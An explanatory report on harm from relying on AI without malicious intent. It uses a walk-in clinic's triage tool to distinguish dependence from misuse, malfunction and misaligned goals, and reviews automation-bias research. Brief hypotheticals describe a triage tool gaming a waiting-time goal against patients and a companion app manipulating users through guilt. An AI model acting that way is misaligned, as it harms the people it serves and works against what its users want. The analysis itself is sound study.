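# Dependence Risks from AI: Harm from Reliance Without Malicious Intent

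## What it means to depend on an AI system

Dependence risks from AI are harms that occur because people, organisations or whole societies rely on AI systems, even though no developer, operator or AI system intends harm. For example, a patient may be harmed when a doctor follows a mistaken automated diagnosis, or a company may be unable to fill its orders during an outage because no employee remembers how to do the work by hand.

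AI is now used widely enough that dependence on it is relevant to a large part of the population. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 45.2% of employed US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier. Among all US adults, the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's polling in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. These figures measure use, which is a poor guide to dependence. The survey behind Nordqvist's figures found that generative AI was used for only 6.3% of total work hours, and a person can use a tool every day and still be able to give it up without losing much.

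### Reliance, overreliance and dependence

A walk-in clinic might buy an AI triage tool that uses each patient's symptoms to score how urgently they need a doctor. For the first few months, the nurses sort the queue themselves and then check the score as a second opinion. This is already *reliance*, which means acting on a system's output or letting it do a task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *appropriate* reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A nurse can fail at this by accepting a wrong score or by overruling a right one. Both errors hurt patients, so "rely less" is not good general advice.

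After a year the scores have been right so often that the nurses no longer make their own assessment first. One evening a man with an unusual kind of heart attack gets a low score, and a nurse who would have caught it the year before leaves him in the waiting room. This is *overreliance*, which means relying on a system where its output is wrong or the task is beyond its competence. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. Trust makes it more likely, and so does automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. But a nurse with forty people waiting may accept a score without trusting it much.

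After three years, the senior nurses who used to triage by hand have retired, and their replacements have never done it. The clinic has cut a post from every shift, the paper protocol is out of date, and the booking software requires a score for every patient. The clinic now has a *dependence* on the tool, meaning its reliance has become hard or impossible to end because the alternatives have gone or decayed. It has lost its *fallback*, a working way to carry on without the system.

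Dependence is not necessarily the last stage of overreliance. Overreliance describes a single act, whereas dependence concerns what else a person or organisation could do. A clinic whose nurses never accepted a wrong score could still lose its fallback procedure through disuse. A traveller who takes one bad tip from a chatbot has overrelied on it without depending on it. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar distinction between single failures of judgment and a lasting pattern they call overdependence, and they hold that each can arise without the other.

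*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a paper about software engineers, defines dependence more broadly, as building a technology into one's routine because it seems useful, efficient or necessary. An engineer who uses a coding assistant every day but could easily give it up would count as dependent. That definition is too broad for thinking about risk because it leaves out how hard it is to stop using the technology.

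### The forms dependence takes

People can find it hard to stop using an AI system for different reasons. In *cognitive* dependence, a skill or the habit of judging for oneself has faded through disuse (called deskilling when a machine has taken over the task). Ibrahim and colleagues concede that some of this loss hardly matters. People who lose speed at mental arithmetic have a calculator that is almost always right, the skill is narrow, and the stakes are usually low. Language models worried them more, partly because the models of 2025 were not reliably correct, and partly because people need the skills at stake (reasoning, writing, judgment) for nearly everything else. The first reason weakens as models improve, but the second does not, since people may still need those skills when no model is available or when they have to decide whether to keep using one.

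*Emotional* dependence works through attachment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) places attachment to AI on a spectrum, from something like a child's harmless fondness for a toy to finding it emotionally difficult or even impossible to part with the technology. People attribute human qualities to a fluent machine largely involuntarily, so attachment can form without the developer intending it, although Gabriel and colleagues add that designing for engagement can encourage it.

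It is also harder to say where emotional reliance goes too far. A nurse who accepts a wrong triage score has fairly clearly relied on it too much, but comfort can't be wrong in that sense. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats emotional reliance as excessive when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or a drain on the person's autonomy. The study examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations and visible harm in 10.5%, so at least half contained the behaviour but no harm visible in the transcript. Neither percentage is an estimate for users at large, because donors are not a random sample and transcripts miss harm that happens away from the screen. The gap is still good evidence that relying on a chatbot for comfort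 is distinct from being harmed by it.

Gabriel and colleagues call dependence *material* when giving up the system would cause practical problems. Their example is a visually impaired person who decides not to register for a healthcare programme that would help with getting around the city, because an AI assistant already does the job. This is sensible until the developer discontinues the assistant. The user gave up the alternative expecting the assistant to keep running, but the developer never committed to that. Users can also suffer emotional and material losses together. In early 2023 Luka discontinued certain features of its Replika companions, which some users had come to treat as friends. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after another companion app, Soulmate, shut down. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that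 a developer whose users depend on a product for essential needs owes them something like a professional's duty of care, including steps to limit the damage if the service has to end.

The clinic in its third year shows the *institutional* form, in which the dependence does not lie in any one person. A nurse who can still triage by hand can do little with the skill if the staffing, software and floor plan are all designed around a score. Ibrahim and colleagues give a similar case, in which medical departments reorganise their workflows around AI and reduce human oversight. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgments of 272 experts, records the view that overreliance grows silently, reinforces itself and becomes extremely difficult to reverse "once institutionalized". This is opinion, not measurement, but the clinic shows why someone would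 hold it, since each step that removed the fallback also saved money.

### How dependence turns into harm

None of these forms is a harm in itself. People rely on machines because doing so usually benefits them. In *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, a Gallup survey report, Jones (2026) found that US employees who use AI at work report gains in speed and creativity, though the users are more likely to have held good jobs to begin with. Such gains can be worth the dependence. Most cities depend on their water mains, and few residents would want to maintain a private well as a backup. If the triage tool sorts patients better than tired nurses did, the clinic's patients are better off despite the dependence, for as long as the tool works and does what the clinic wants.

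Harm needs something further, and there are three things that can supply it.

1. *The system is wrong.* The man with the heart attack waits too long. A single careless act of reliance is enough for this, but dependence makes it worse, because fewer people remain who could notice the mistake or recognise a pattern of them.
2. *The system is unavailable.* The supplier has an outage, goes out of business or withdraws the product. The tool may never have produced a wrong score in its life, and the clinic still cannot sort its waiting room.
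3. *People need to change or stop the system and cannot.* Suppose the tool runs well, but the clinic now serves many more elderly patients and wants different priorities, or the supplier triples the price. The director still has the formal authority to switch the tool off. What has gone is effective command, the practical ability to understand, judge, correct and stop it at a bearable cost.

A loss is a *dependence harm* if people would have avoided it, or suffered much less, had they relied less on the AI system or kept an alternative. If the tool misses an illness so rare that no nurse would have spotted it either, dependence had little to do with the harm to the patient. A day-long outage only slows the clinic down if the nurses switch to a well-rehearsed paper protocol.

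### Early history of the idea

The worry about depending on machines is much older than computers. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter "Darwin Among the Machines", signed "Cellarius" and now in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Half in jest, Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that would one day hold supremacy over mankind. He allowed that people would probably be better off under the machines, much as a well-kept horse is better off than a wild one, but he still called for every machine to be destroyed. If that was impossible in the present state of human affairs, he wrote, then "the mischief is already done". Whether people could stop using a machine is a usable test of whether they depend on it. But Butler was too quick to conclude that people who cannot stop are in servitude, since people cannot give up farming either and few of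 them would call that servitude.

E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes a society that loses its fallback. Its people live in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. The authorities abolish respirators, the only means of visiting the surface, and hardly anyone objects because few people go there. As workers get better at their own duties on the Machine, they understand their neighbours' duties less, until nobody understands the whole. When small things begin to fail, people complain about the spoiled music and the stinking bath water, then get used to both and stop complaining. The committee in charge of repairs announces that the repair apparatus needs repair. When the whole system finally breaks down, people in the tunnels scream for respirators. The story is fiction, not evidence, but it contains all three routes to harm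 and has no villain, since even the Central Committee only gives way to pressures whose source no one can name.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he argued that if the machine acts faster than they can follow, their criticism may come long after it could do any good. Machines that learn make this harder, because the designer and the operator lose track of many of the steps between input and conclusion. Being able to intervene is not enough, because people may have an off switch and not know until too late when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because no signals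 arrive about where the limbs are. He also gave the example of a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Wiener was concerned with speed, while the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, of University College London, was concerned with practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. It argues that a designer who regards human operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, without the easy parts. In practice, these tasks amount to watching the machine and taking over, or fetching someone who can, when it fails.

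An operator who takes over from an automated system needs manual skill, knowledge of the process, and a sense of what the process is doing right now. When bringing a process to a new level, an experienced operator makes few adjustments and gets there smoothly, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. This skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automatics may have become a novice again. Operators build up knowledge of the process by trying things and seeing what happens, and they retrieve it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching alone does little. Bainbridge noted that operators in manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who responds to a sudden alarm has to act without that feel. Operators usually take over when something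 has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average, but they have less because they have relied on automation.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Vigilance experiments have shown that when almost nothing happens, even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the plant installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator is then asked to check the computer's decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Nobody can verify such decisions in real time, so the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions,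 it is unclear how it could be good enough to accept or reject them.

Automation leaves people with the hardest parts of the work but takes away the practice they need to do them. The effect may also be delayed. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants at the time relied on the skills of operators who had learned on manual ones, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. A plant could keep an excellent record for years while fewer of its operators were able to take over if the automation failed.

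Only some of this applies to a clinic or an office. The half-hour limit does not apply directly to a nurse who reads scores all day, because the scores keep changing. A clinic that loses its tool also usually has minutes to think, while a reactor operator may have only seconds. The loss of skill and the difficulty of checking a superior system carry over much better, and checking gets harder as AI improves. Bainbridge also cited results that favour automation. In one simulator study, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complicated cockpit. In another, pilots facing an aircraft emergency reported planning more deeply with the autopilot on, presumably because it left them free to think.

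Bainbridge suggests practical remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, train on simulators, though they can't rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is past control. Training is the expensive remedy, and Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most of it. For the clinic, that would mean paying nurses to keep triaging some patients by hand, even though the tool rarely gets one wrong.

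## How dependence harm differs from misuse, malfunction and misaligned goals

When an AI system contributes to an injury or loss, investigators usually look for a culprit or a fault. A dependence harm may have neither, so they can easily misclassify it and choose the wrong remedy. Better passwords will keep intruders out of a clinic's computers, for example, but they won't help nurses who have forgotten how to triage because they relied on an AI system.

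### Four questions

Four questions, asked in order, separate dependence harm from its neighbours.

1. *Did any person intend harm?* If so, the harm is misuse, the use of an AI system by someone who intends harm.
2. *Did the AI system pursue a goal against its users?* If so, the harm comes from misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what the system's developers or users want.
3. *Did the system malfunction?* A malfunction is an error or breakdown in which a system fails to do what its makers built it to do. A yes here does not end the inquiry.
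4. *Would people have avoided the harm, or suffered much less, had they relied less on the system or kept an alternative?* If so, it is a dependence harm, whether or not something also broke.

A yes to either of the first two questions is enough to identify the origin of the harm. Answering the last question is still useful in those cases because it shows how much dependence added to the damage.

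*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-wide AI risks in a similar way, by whose actions led to the risk, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from the fault trees of safety engineers, in which the branches at each step cover every possibility. Critch and Russell add that a classification must also reveal new risks or point to useful remedies, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case and teach nothing.

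Intent passes that test. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) matches intentional risks with measures such as checking who the customers are and disrupting malicious use, and unintentional risks with clearer accountability and research into why incidents happened. Chin treats a model's competence separately. A model can do harm by failing at something people want or by succeeding at something they don't want, and Chin's entry for the gradual loss of human control doesn't specify which. Similarly, people can depend on a system that works badly or on one that works very well, so the third question can't settle the matter.

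The UK government's Office for Science made some of the same distinctions in a 2023 paper on the most capable AI models. It listed overreliance that people cannot undo as a separate risk from malicious use, misapplication by well-meaning people, poor performance and loss of control.

### One outcome, four origins

Suppose that in one year the walk-in clinic with the AI triage tool sends home four patients who should have gone to hospital. The patients suffer equally in each of the following versions of this case.

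In the misuse version, a former employee with a grudge still has a working login and uses it to lower the scores of people who come in with chest pain.

In the misaligned version, the supplier trained the tool to shorten waiting times, but the staff want the sickest patients seen first. The tool gives low scores to patients with complicated symptoms because it has learned that the queue moves fastest when they leave.

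In the malfunction version, the tool normally detects a faint pattern in heart traces that no nurse can see, but a bad update disables this feature for a few weeks. Nurses working without the tool would also have sent the four people home, so relying on it less would not have helped those four people.

In the dependence version, the tool does what the supplier promised. The manual warns that it misses one serious case in two hundred and tells clinics to have a nurse check every patient as well. The clinic did so in its first year but has since cut the nurse's post, and the newer nurses never learned to triage.

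| Version | Answers that settle it | What would prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes to question 1 | Cancel logins when staff leave |
| Misaligned goals | No to 1, yes to 2 | Retrain the tool on what happens to patients |
| Malfunction | No to 1 and 2, yes to 3, no to 4 | Test updates before installing them |
| Dependence | No to 1, 2 and 3, yes to 4 | Bring back the nurse's own look at each patient |

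### Less reliance compared with what?

The fourth question is weak because, in a trivial sense, less reliance would have prevented every harm from an AI system, since none would have occurred without the system. If that were enough to make a harm count as dependence, the term would cover everything that goes wrong with AI.

Whether AI made an outcome worse depends on what would realistically have happened without it, including the mistakes people would have made. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) applies this standard to accidents. Accidents happen without AI too, so AI makes matters worse only if it causes more accidental harm than whatever it replaced.

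In the dependence version, suppose the clinic sees 800 serious cases a year. The tool alone misses 4. Nurses alone would miss 16, because they get tired and the waiting room is crowded. The tool and a nurse together would miss 1. If the clinic went back to nurses alone, it would wrongly send home twelve more patients a year. If it had kept a nurse's check alongside the tool, three of the four patients the tool missed would have been safe, so the harm to those three is the dependence harm. A cardiologist at the front desk might have caught the fourth, but few walk-in clinics could have hired one.

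These numbers are invented, and a real clinic would struggle to estimate the real ones. It may know how often the tool is wrong, but it can learn what nurses would have caught only if some of them keep doing the second look. A clinic that has dropped the second look has therefore lost its best way to measure how useful that step was.

Whether preventing the harm was worth the cost is a separate question, since the money for the nurse's salary may have paid for a vaccination programme that saved more than three people.

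### When a fault gets through

Malfunction and dependence often occur together. Suppose a bad update makes a clinic's triage tool score heart attacks as heartburn. In the clinic's first year with the tool, a nurse sees a grey, sweating man with a low score, sends him to hospital anyway and reports the problem that afternoon. In the third year, the clinic sends four heart attack patients home before anyone suspects the tool. The fault is the same in both cases, but by the third year the staff rely on the scores too much to catch it in time.

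The clinic should record the incident as both a malfunction and a case of dependence. If it records only a malfunction, the supplier will fix the bug, but the clinic will be just as exposed to the next one. Recording only dependence would give the supplier no reason to test its updates more carefully. The malfunction is also easier to notice because it can be traced to a date and a line of code, whereas the clinic lost its safeguard gradually, over two years of retirements and budget meetings.

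### Looking past the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticised the then common practice of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. By misuse they meant unethical use, most clearly use with malicious motives, and by accidents they meant harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. They argued that both categories tend to direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, where a person misused the technology or a system misbehaved. Policymakers then favour remedies at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to add a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings, and how existing incentives shape the way people build and use it.

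Their historical example is the railways of 1914. According to a prominent interpretation of the First World War, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments to make mobilisation decisions quickly and all at once. On this view, the timetables helped cause and widen a war that many scholars attribute largely to defensive decisions and uncertainty. Nobody had misused the trains, and they ran as intended. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the case is an illustration rather than proof. If the interpretation is right, the case looks a lot like dependence, because governments that had planned around the timetables had no workable way to mobilise slowly or in part.

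Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide. One way to recognise a structural risk is to imagine that a single person had behaved better. If the risk stays about the same, its causes lie in the circumstances that person acted in. Replacing one careless nurse in the clinic's third year would change little, since the next nurse would also have forty people waiting and no training in triage. By contrast, a traveller who follows one bad tip from a chatbot could have avoided the trouble by checking a map.

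Dependence harm and structural risk therefore overlap but are not the same. The traveller's trouble came from dependence and has no deep structural cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a structural risk in which AI makes nuclear submarines easier to track, and a state that fears for its weapons escalates first in a crisis. That state need not rely on AI for anything, so structural risk can also arise without dependence.

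What looks like a plain malfunction can have structural causes. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. A better vision system would not have addressed these pressures.

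Critch and Russell apply the structural idea in a category for harms for which no one is primarily responsible. Their example is the flash crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later intervened and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell worry about cases where they could not. They compare a society that depends critically on AI to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else.

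### Dependence in the incident record

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six mechanisms of harm based on past incidents. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Hoffmann works, had earlier annotated more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses. For each entry, they traced the "chain of harm", the series of events between a system's deployment and the damage. Hoffmann looked for patterns that recurred in these chains.

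| Mechanism | What happens |
|---|---|
| *Intentional* | |
| Harm by design | A developer builds the system for a harmful purpose |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with the system against its developer's intentions |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes or stops what the system does |
| *Unintentional* | |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased output |
| Failures of human oversight | People who should catch and overrule a bad output fail to do so |
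| Integration harm | A working system does harm as a side effect of where and how people deploy it |

The original incidents were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore sorted a new random sample of 200 incidents to see whether the six mechanisms still fitted. AI failures contributed to 89 of them. Another 48 were either misuse or harm by design, but too little was known about the AI system to say which. Most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms. The counts total more than 200 because an incident can involve several mechanisms, and Hoffmann notes that poor model performance and failed oversight occur together. This is reasonable evidence that the categories cover newer cases, but weaker evidence that other people would sort the incidents the same way, since Hoffmann both devised and applied the categories.

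Failures of human oversight most closely resemble overreliance. A person keeps the formal right to decide but defers to the machine, sometimes out of automation bias and sometimes because the institution makes disagreement risky. Doctors, for example, may fear losing their licences if they depart from a patient's risk score. Integration harm most closely resembles the kind of dependence in which nothing malfunctions. Hoffmann thinks it is often overlooked because people struggle to foresee everything a new tool will change in a workplace.

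Neither category matches dependence harm exactly. One of Hoffmann's cases of integration harm is a scheduling system that gave Starbucks workers erratic hours. If a human manager with the same orders to save money would have drawn up a similar rota, reliance on the software contributed little to the harm. Some dependence harms also do not fit any of the six mechanisms well. CSET's method requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm, but a triage tool that has stopped running because its supplier went bankrupt has no behaviour to link.

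The incident record is also a poor guide to how common dependence harm is. Hoffmann acknowledges that the database relies on journalists, who prefer dramatic stories, so it probably underrepresents integration harm relative to misuse. Some harms never take the form of an incident. Hoffmann's examples include the damage that overreliance on AI may do to education and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. A low count of such cases is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

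### Dependence in the MIT repository

A much larger collection covers risks that people have described, whether or not they have happened. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a project led from MIT, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They coded each risk, where the description allowed it, in three ways:

- *Entity*: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, with "other" for interactions between the two and for unclear cases.
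- *Intent*: whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- *Timing*: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35% of the total, and the rest were unclear. The most common combination was intentional harm caused by humans after deployment, at 18%, followed by unintentional harm caused by AI systems after deployment, at 14%. Most dependence harms seem to belong in two much smaller groups of unintentional risks after deployment, those caused by humans (4%) and those in the "other" group (2%).

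The percentages measure how often a risk appears in the frameworks. Slattery and colleagues did not assess how likely or severe any risk is, so the percentages do not show that dependence is a small problem. The coding also requires a choice of cause, which is difficult for dependence. When a nurse accepts a wrong score from an AI tool, one coder could name the nurse as the cause and another the tool. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from interactions between people and AI, and that earlier frameworks rarely theorised about those interactions.

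They also sorted the risks by subject. Entry 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", covers people who trust AI systems too much, depend on them emotionally or materially, or use them in critical situations such as a medical emergency. Entry 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may lose control over their lives or become "cognitively enfeebled". Each appears in about a third of the documents, compared with 56% for lack of capability or robustness (entry 7.3, roughly what this report calls malfunction) and 49% for AI that pursues its own goals (entry 7.1).

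Entries 5.1 and 5.2 are the natural place to look for dependence risks, but their boundaries differ from those set by the four questions. Entry 5.1 includes malicious actors who exploit a user's trust to harvest personal information, which counts as misuse under the first question. Neither description covers what happens when a system people need is unavailable.

### Hard cases about intent

The first question allows only two answers, intended or unintended, but Hoffmann concedes that intent is a spectrum. Some harms are unforeseeable and others are plainly deliberate, but many result from negligence or from reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm. An outsider would need to know how a company made its decisions to classify these cases with confidence, and that information is rarely public. Hoffmann therefore presumes that a borderline harm was unintentional unless there is evidence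 to the contrary.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, the online version of the collection, defines an intentional risk differently, as one due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". By that wording, a company that foresees a harm and goes ahead anyway would count as acting intentionally, even if nobody there wants anyone hurt.

The narrower meaning of "intend" works better for separating dependence from misuse. In this sense, a person intends harm if the harm is their aim or a means to their aim. A person who intends harm will look for ways around a safeguard, while a careless company may install the safeguard once a law or a lawsuit makes carelessness expensive. The drawback of the narrower meaning is that "unintended" can sound like "blameless", even though people can be to blame for harm they didn't intend.

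If the clinic's director never reads the manual, and so nobody learns that a nurse should look at every patient, the resulting harm is a dependence harm that is also the director's fault, through negligence.

A supplier is reckless if it knows that its diagnostic tool misses unusual heart attacks but leaves the warning out of the manual to protect sales. The resulting deaths are unintended in the narrow sense that the supplier would prefer nobody died, but it seems wrong to classify them with deaths caused by an honest mistake. Critch and Russell use a separate category, "willful indifference", for harm from AI whose creators are unconcerned about its moral consequences. They argue that inventing safer methods is not enough to deal with such companies. Outsiders must also be able to audit them, and their AI systems must be interpretable enough that the companies can't easily ignore the harm.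 This is a good reason to record recklessness alongside a harm's origin. The narrow meaning of "unintended" also has limits, because the more certain the supplier was that people would die, the less it matters that it hoped they wouldn't.

When a companion app keeps a lonely user talking for six hours a day, the type of harm depends on its cause. If the developer set out to make people compulsive users because compulsive users pay, the harm was a means to profit and counts as misuse. If the developer asked only for longer conversations and the app learned to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, the app pursued a goal against its users. That is a misaligned goal, even though it suited the developer. If the user became attached to pleasant company without anyone intending it, and the attachment crowds out the user's friends, the result is a dependence harm. These cases can look identical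 from outside. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to see what the developer optimised for, what its own tests showed and what it did about the results.

**An attacker who exploits dependence.** A criminal gang locks the clinic out of its triage tool and demands a ransom. The gang picked this clinic because it cannot work without the tool. This is misuse in the terms used here, because somebody intended harm (Hoffmann would call it an attack on an AI system). But with a rehearsed paper protocol, the clinic could have stayed open and refused to pay. Dependence made the clinic a more attractive target and the damage worse, though it did not cause the attack. Better security and a better fallback would both have helped, but an investigator who stopped after classifying the case as misuse would recommend only better security.

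A student has a chatbot write an essay and hands it in. Slattery and colleagues classify this kind of coursework as fraud, because the student gains an unfair advantage. Hoffmann calls it misuse for a non-malicious purpose and notes that students may harm their own learning, but leaves it out of the misuse category. Both treatments make sense, because unfairness to classmates and harm to the student's own learning are separate harms. The unfairness comes from cheating, and would be the same if an older sister had written the essay.

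When a student hands in an essay written by a chatbot, the lost writing practice is a dependence harm. The teacher set the essay for that practice, and the student would have gotten it by writing the essay. The student meant to deceive the teacher but did not mean to stay bad at writing, and the chatbot did what the student asked without malfunctioning. This isn't overreliance in the strict sense either, since the essay may be excellent and well within the chatbot's competence. A better chatbot does not solve the problem and may make it worse, because a student has less reason to do the work when the chatbot's essay is sure to get a good mark.

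## Why people accept wrong answers from AI

People usually accept wrong answers from an AI system because its previous answers were worth accepting. Suppose a nurse can always detect a wrong score from the clinic's triage tool by assessing the patient for five minutes. If the tool is wrong about one patient in twenty, the nurse finds an error for every 100 minutes of checking, on average. At one in fifty, finding an error takes more than four hours. At one in a thousand, it takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks, and the nurse spends nearly all of that time confirming correct scores.

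People can gradually stop checking an AI's answers without ever deciding to. A nurse might skip checking an AI's score on a busy evening. If nothing bad happens, the next check is easier to skip. A wrong score looks just like a right one, so when one turns up, the nurse has no particular reason to question it.

People may accept a wrong answer from AI because of automation bias or complacency. A nurse shows automation bias by sending a man home because an AI triage tool gave him a low risk score, even though the nurse can see that he is grey and sweating. If the nurse never looks at him because the tool raised no alert, that is complacency, the habit of not checking because the tool usually catches problems.

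*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. A recruiter uses a machine's signal to work out the probability P that a job candidate is good. The recruiter can then go along with the signal or study the application, which takes effort C (between 0 and ½) but guarantees the right decision. If a right decision is worth 1, studying yields 1 − C, and going along with the signal yields P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. Studying is worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, a recruiter who is 95% sure that a candidate is good won't study the application, and will be wrong about one such candidate in twenty.

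A more precise machine pushes P towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter studies fewer applications. In this model, decisions are perfect with a useless machine, because the recruiter is unsure about everyone and works hard, and also with a perfect machine, because no work is needed. Between these extremes, accuracy first falls and then recovers as the machine improves. The model overstates accuracy with a useless machine, because real people make mistakes even when they try hard. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this and expects that in a more realistic model accuracy would still dip, but would end up higher than it began.

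### How a better system can let more errors through

The *overreliance rate* is the share of a system's wrong outputs that people accept, and the *underreliance rate* is the share of its right outputs that people reject. The number of wrong outputs that people accept equals the number of cases times the system's error rate times the overreliance rate.

Suppose a hospital replaces an AI system with a more accurate one, and its staff become less watchful as a result.

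| In 10,000 cases | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 200 |
| Share that staff catch | 80% | 30% |
| Overreliance rate | 20% | 70% |
| Errors that pass | 100 | 140 |

The new system makes less than half as many errors, but 40 more errors reach patients because the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5 while the overreliance rate rose by a factor of 3.5. If the staff had still caught at least half of the errors, no more would have reached patients than before.

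These numbers are invented, and they don't imply that better systems usually do more damage. Once the error rate drops below 1%, fewer than 100 errors can pass even if nobody checks. But the hospital permanently loses protection against months when the error rate rises. If a faulty update pushes the rate back up to 5% and the staff still catch only 30% of errors, 350 pass, compared with 100 when the staff were checking more closely.

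People may also catch a smaller share of AI errors even if they check just as carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that more capable systems produce more convincing outputs, which makes the remaining errors harder to detect.

Rejecting right answers can also add many errors, because there are so many of them. The new system is right 9,800 times and wrong 200 times. If the staff wrongly overrule only 1% of the right answers, they add 98 errors to the 140 they fail to catch, for a total of 238. If they had accepted every answer, there would have been 200.

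### Measuring reliance

To calculate either rate, researchers have to know which outputs were wrong and whether people relied on them. The simplest measure of reliance is how often people's final answers agree with the AI's, but this includes people who would have given the same answer anyway. A better measure is the share of people who start with a different answer and then switch to the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move towards the advice as a fraction of the gap between it and their first estimate. Someone who guesses 100, is told 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

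Ibrahim and colleagues argue that all of these measures work poorly for chatbots. A person who spends an hour drafting a business plan with a chatbot doesn't accept or reject its advice all at once. They may keep its structure, discard half its claims and absorb its framing of the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the chatbot's text people keep, whether they open the sources, and how often they accept errors that researchers have planted.

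They also propose judging reliance by its outcome when no answer is plainly correct. Under this definition, a user overrelies if they rely on the model and don't get the outcome they wanted. That seems too simple for any single case, because a person can follow sound career advice and still lose their job in a recession, and it would be odd to call that overreliance. The definition works better for averages over many users, where luck matters less.

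### Radiologists and recruiters

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) is the best-known medical experiment on automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, though the experiment used no working AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

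*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so the drops include any help the right suggestions gave.

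Sánchez cautions that the error rate was far higher than in practice and that no patient's health depended on the ratings. Radiologists would probably take more care with a real patient, so they may be less likely to accept a wrong answer. But the lower error rate in clinical use may make them more likely to accept one, because a tool that is wrong once a month gives people far fewer chances to become suspicious than one that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40.

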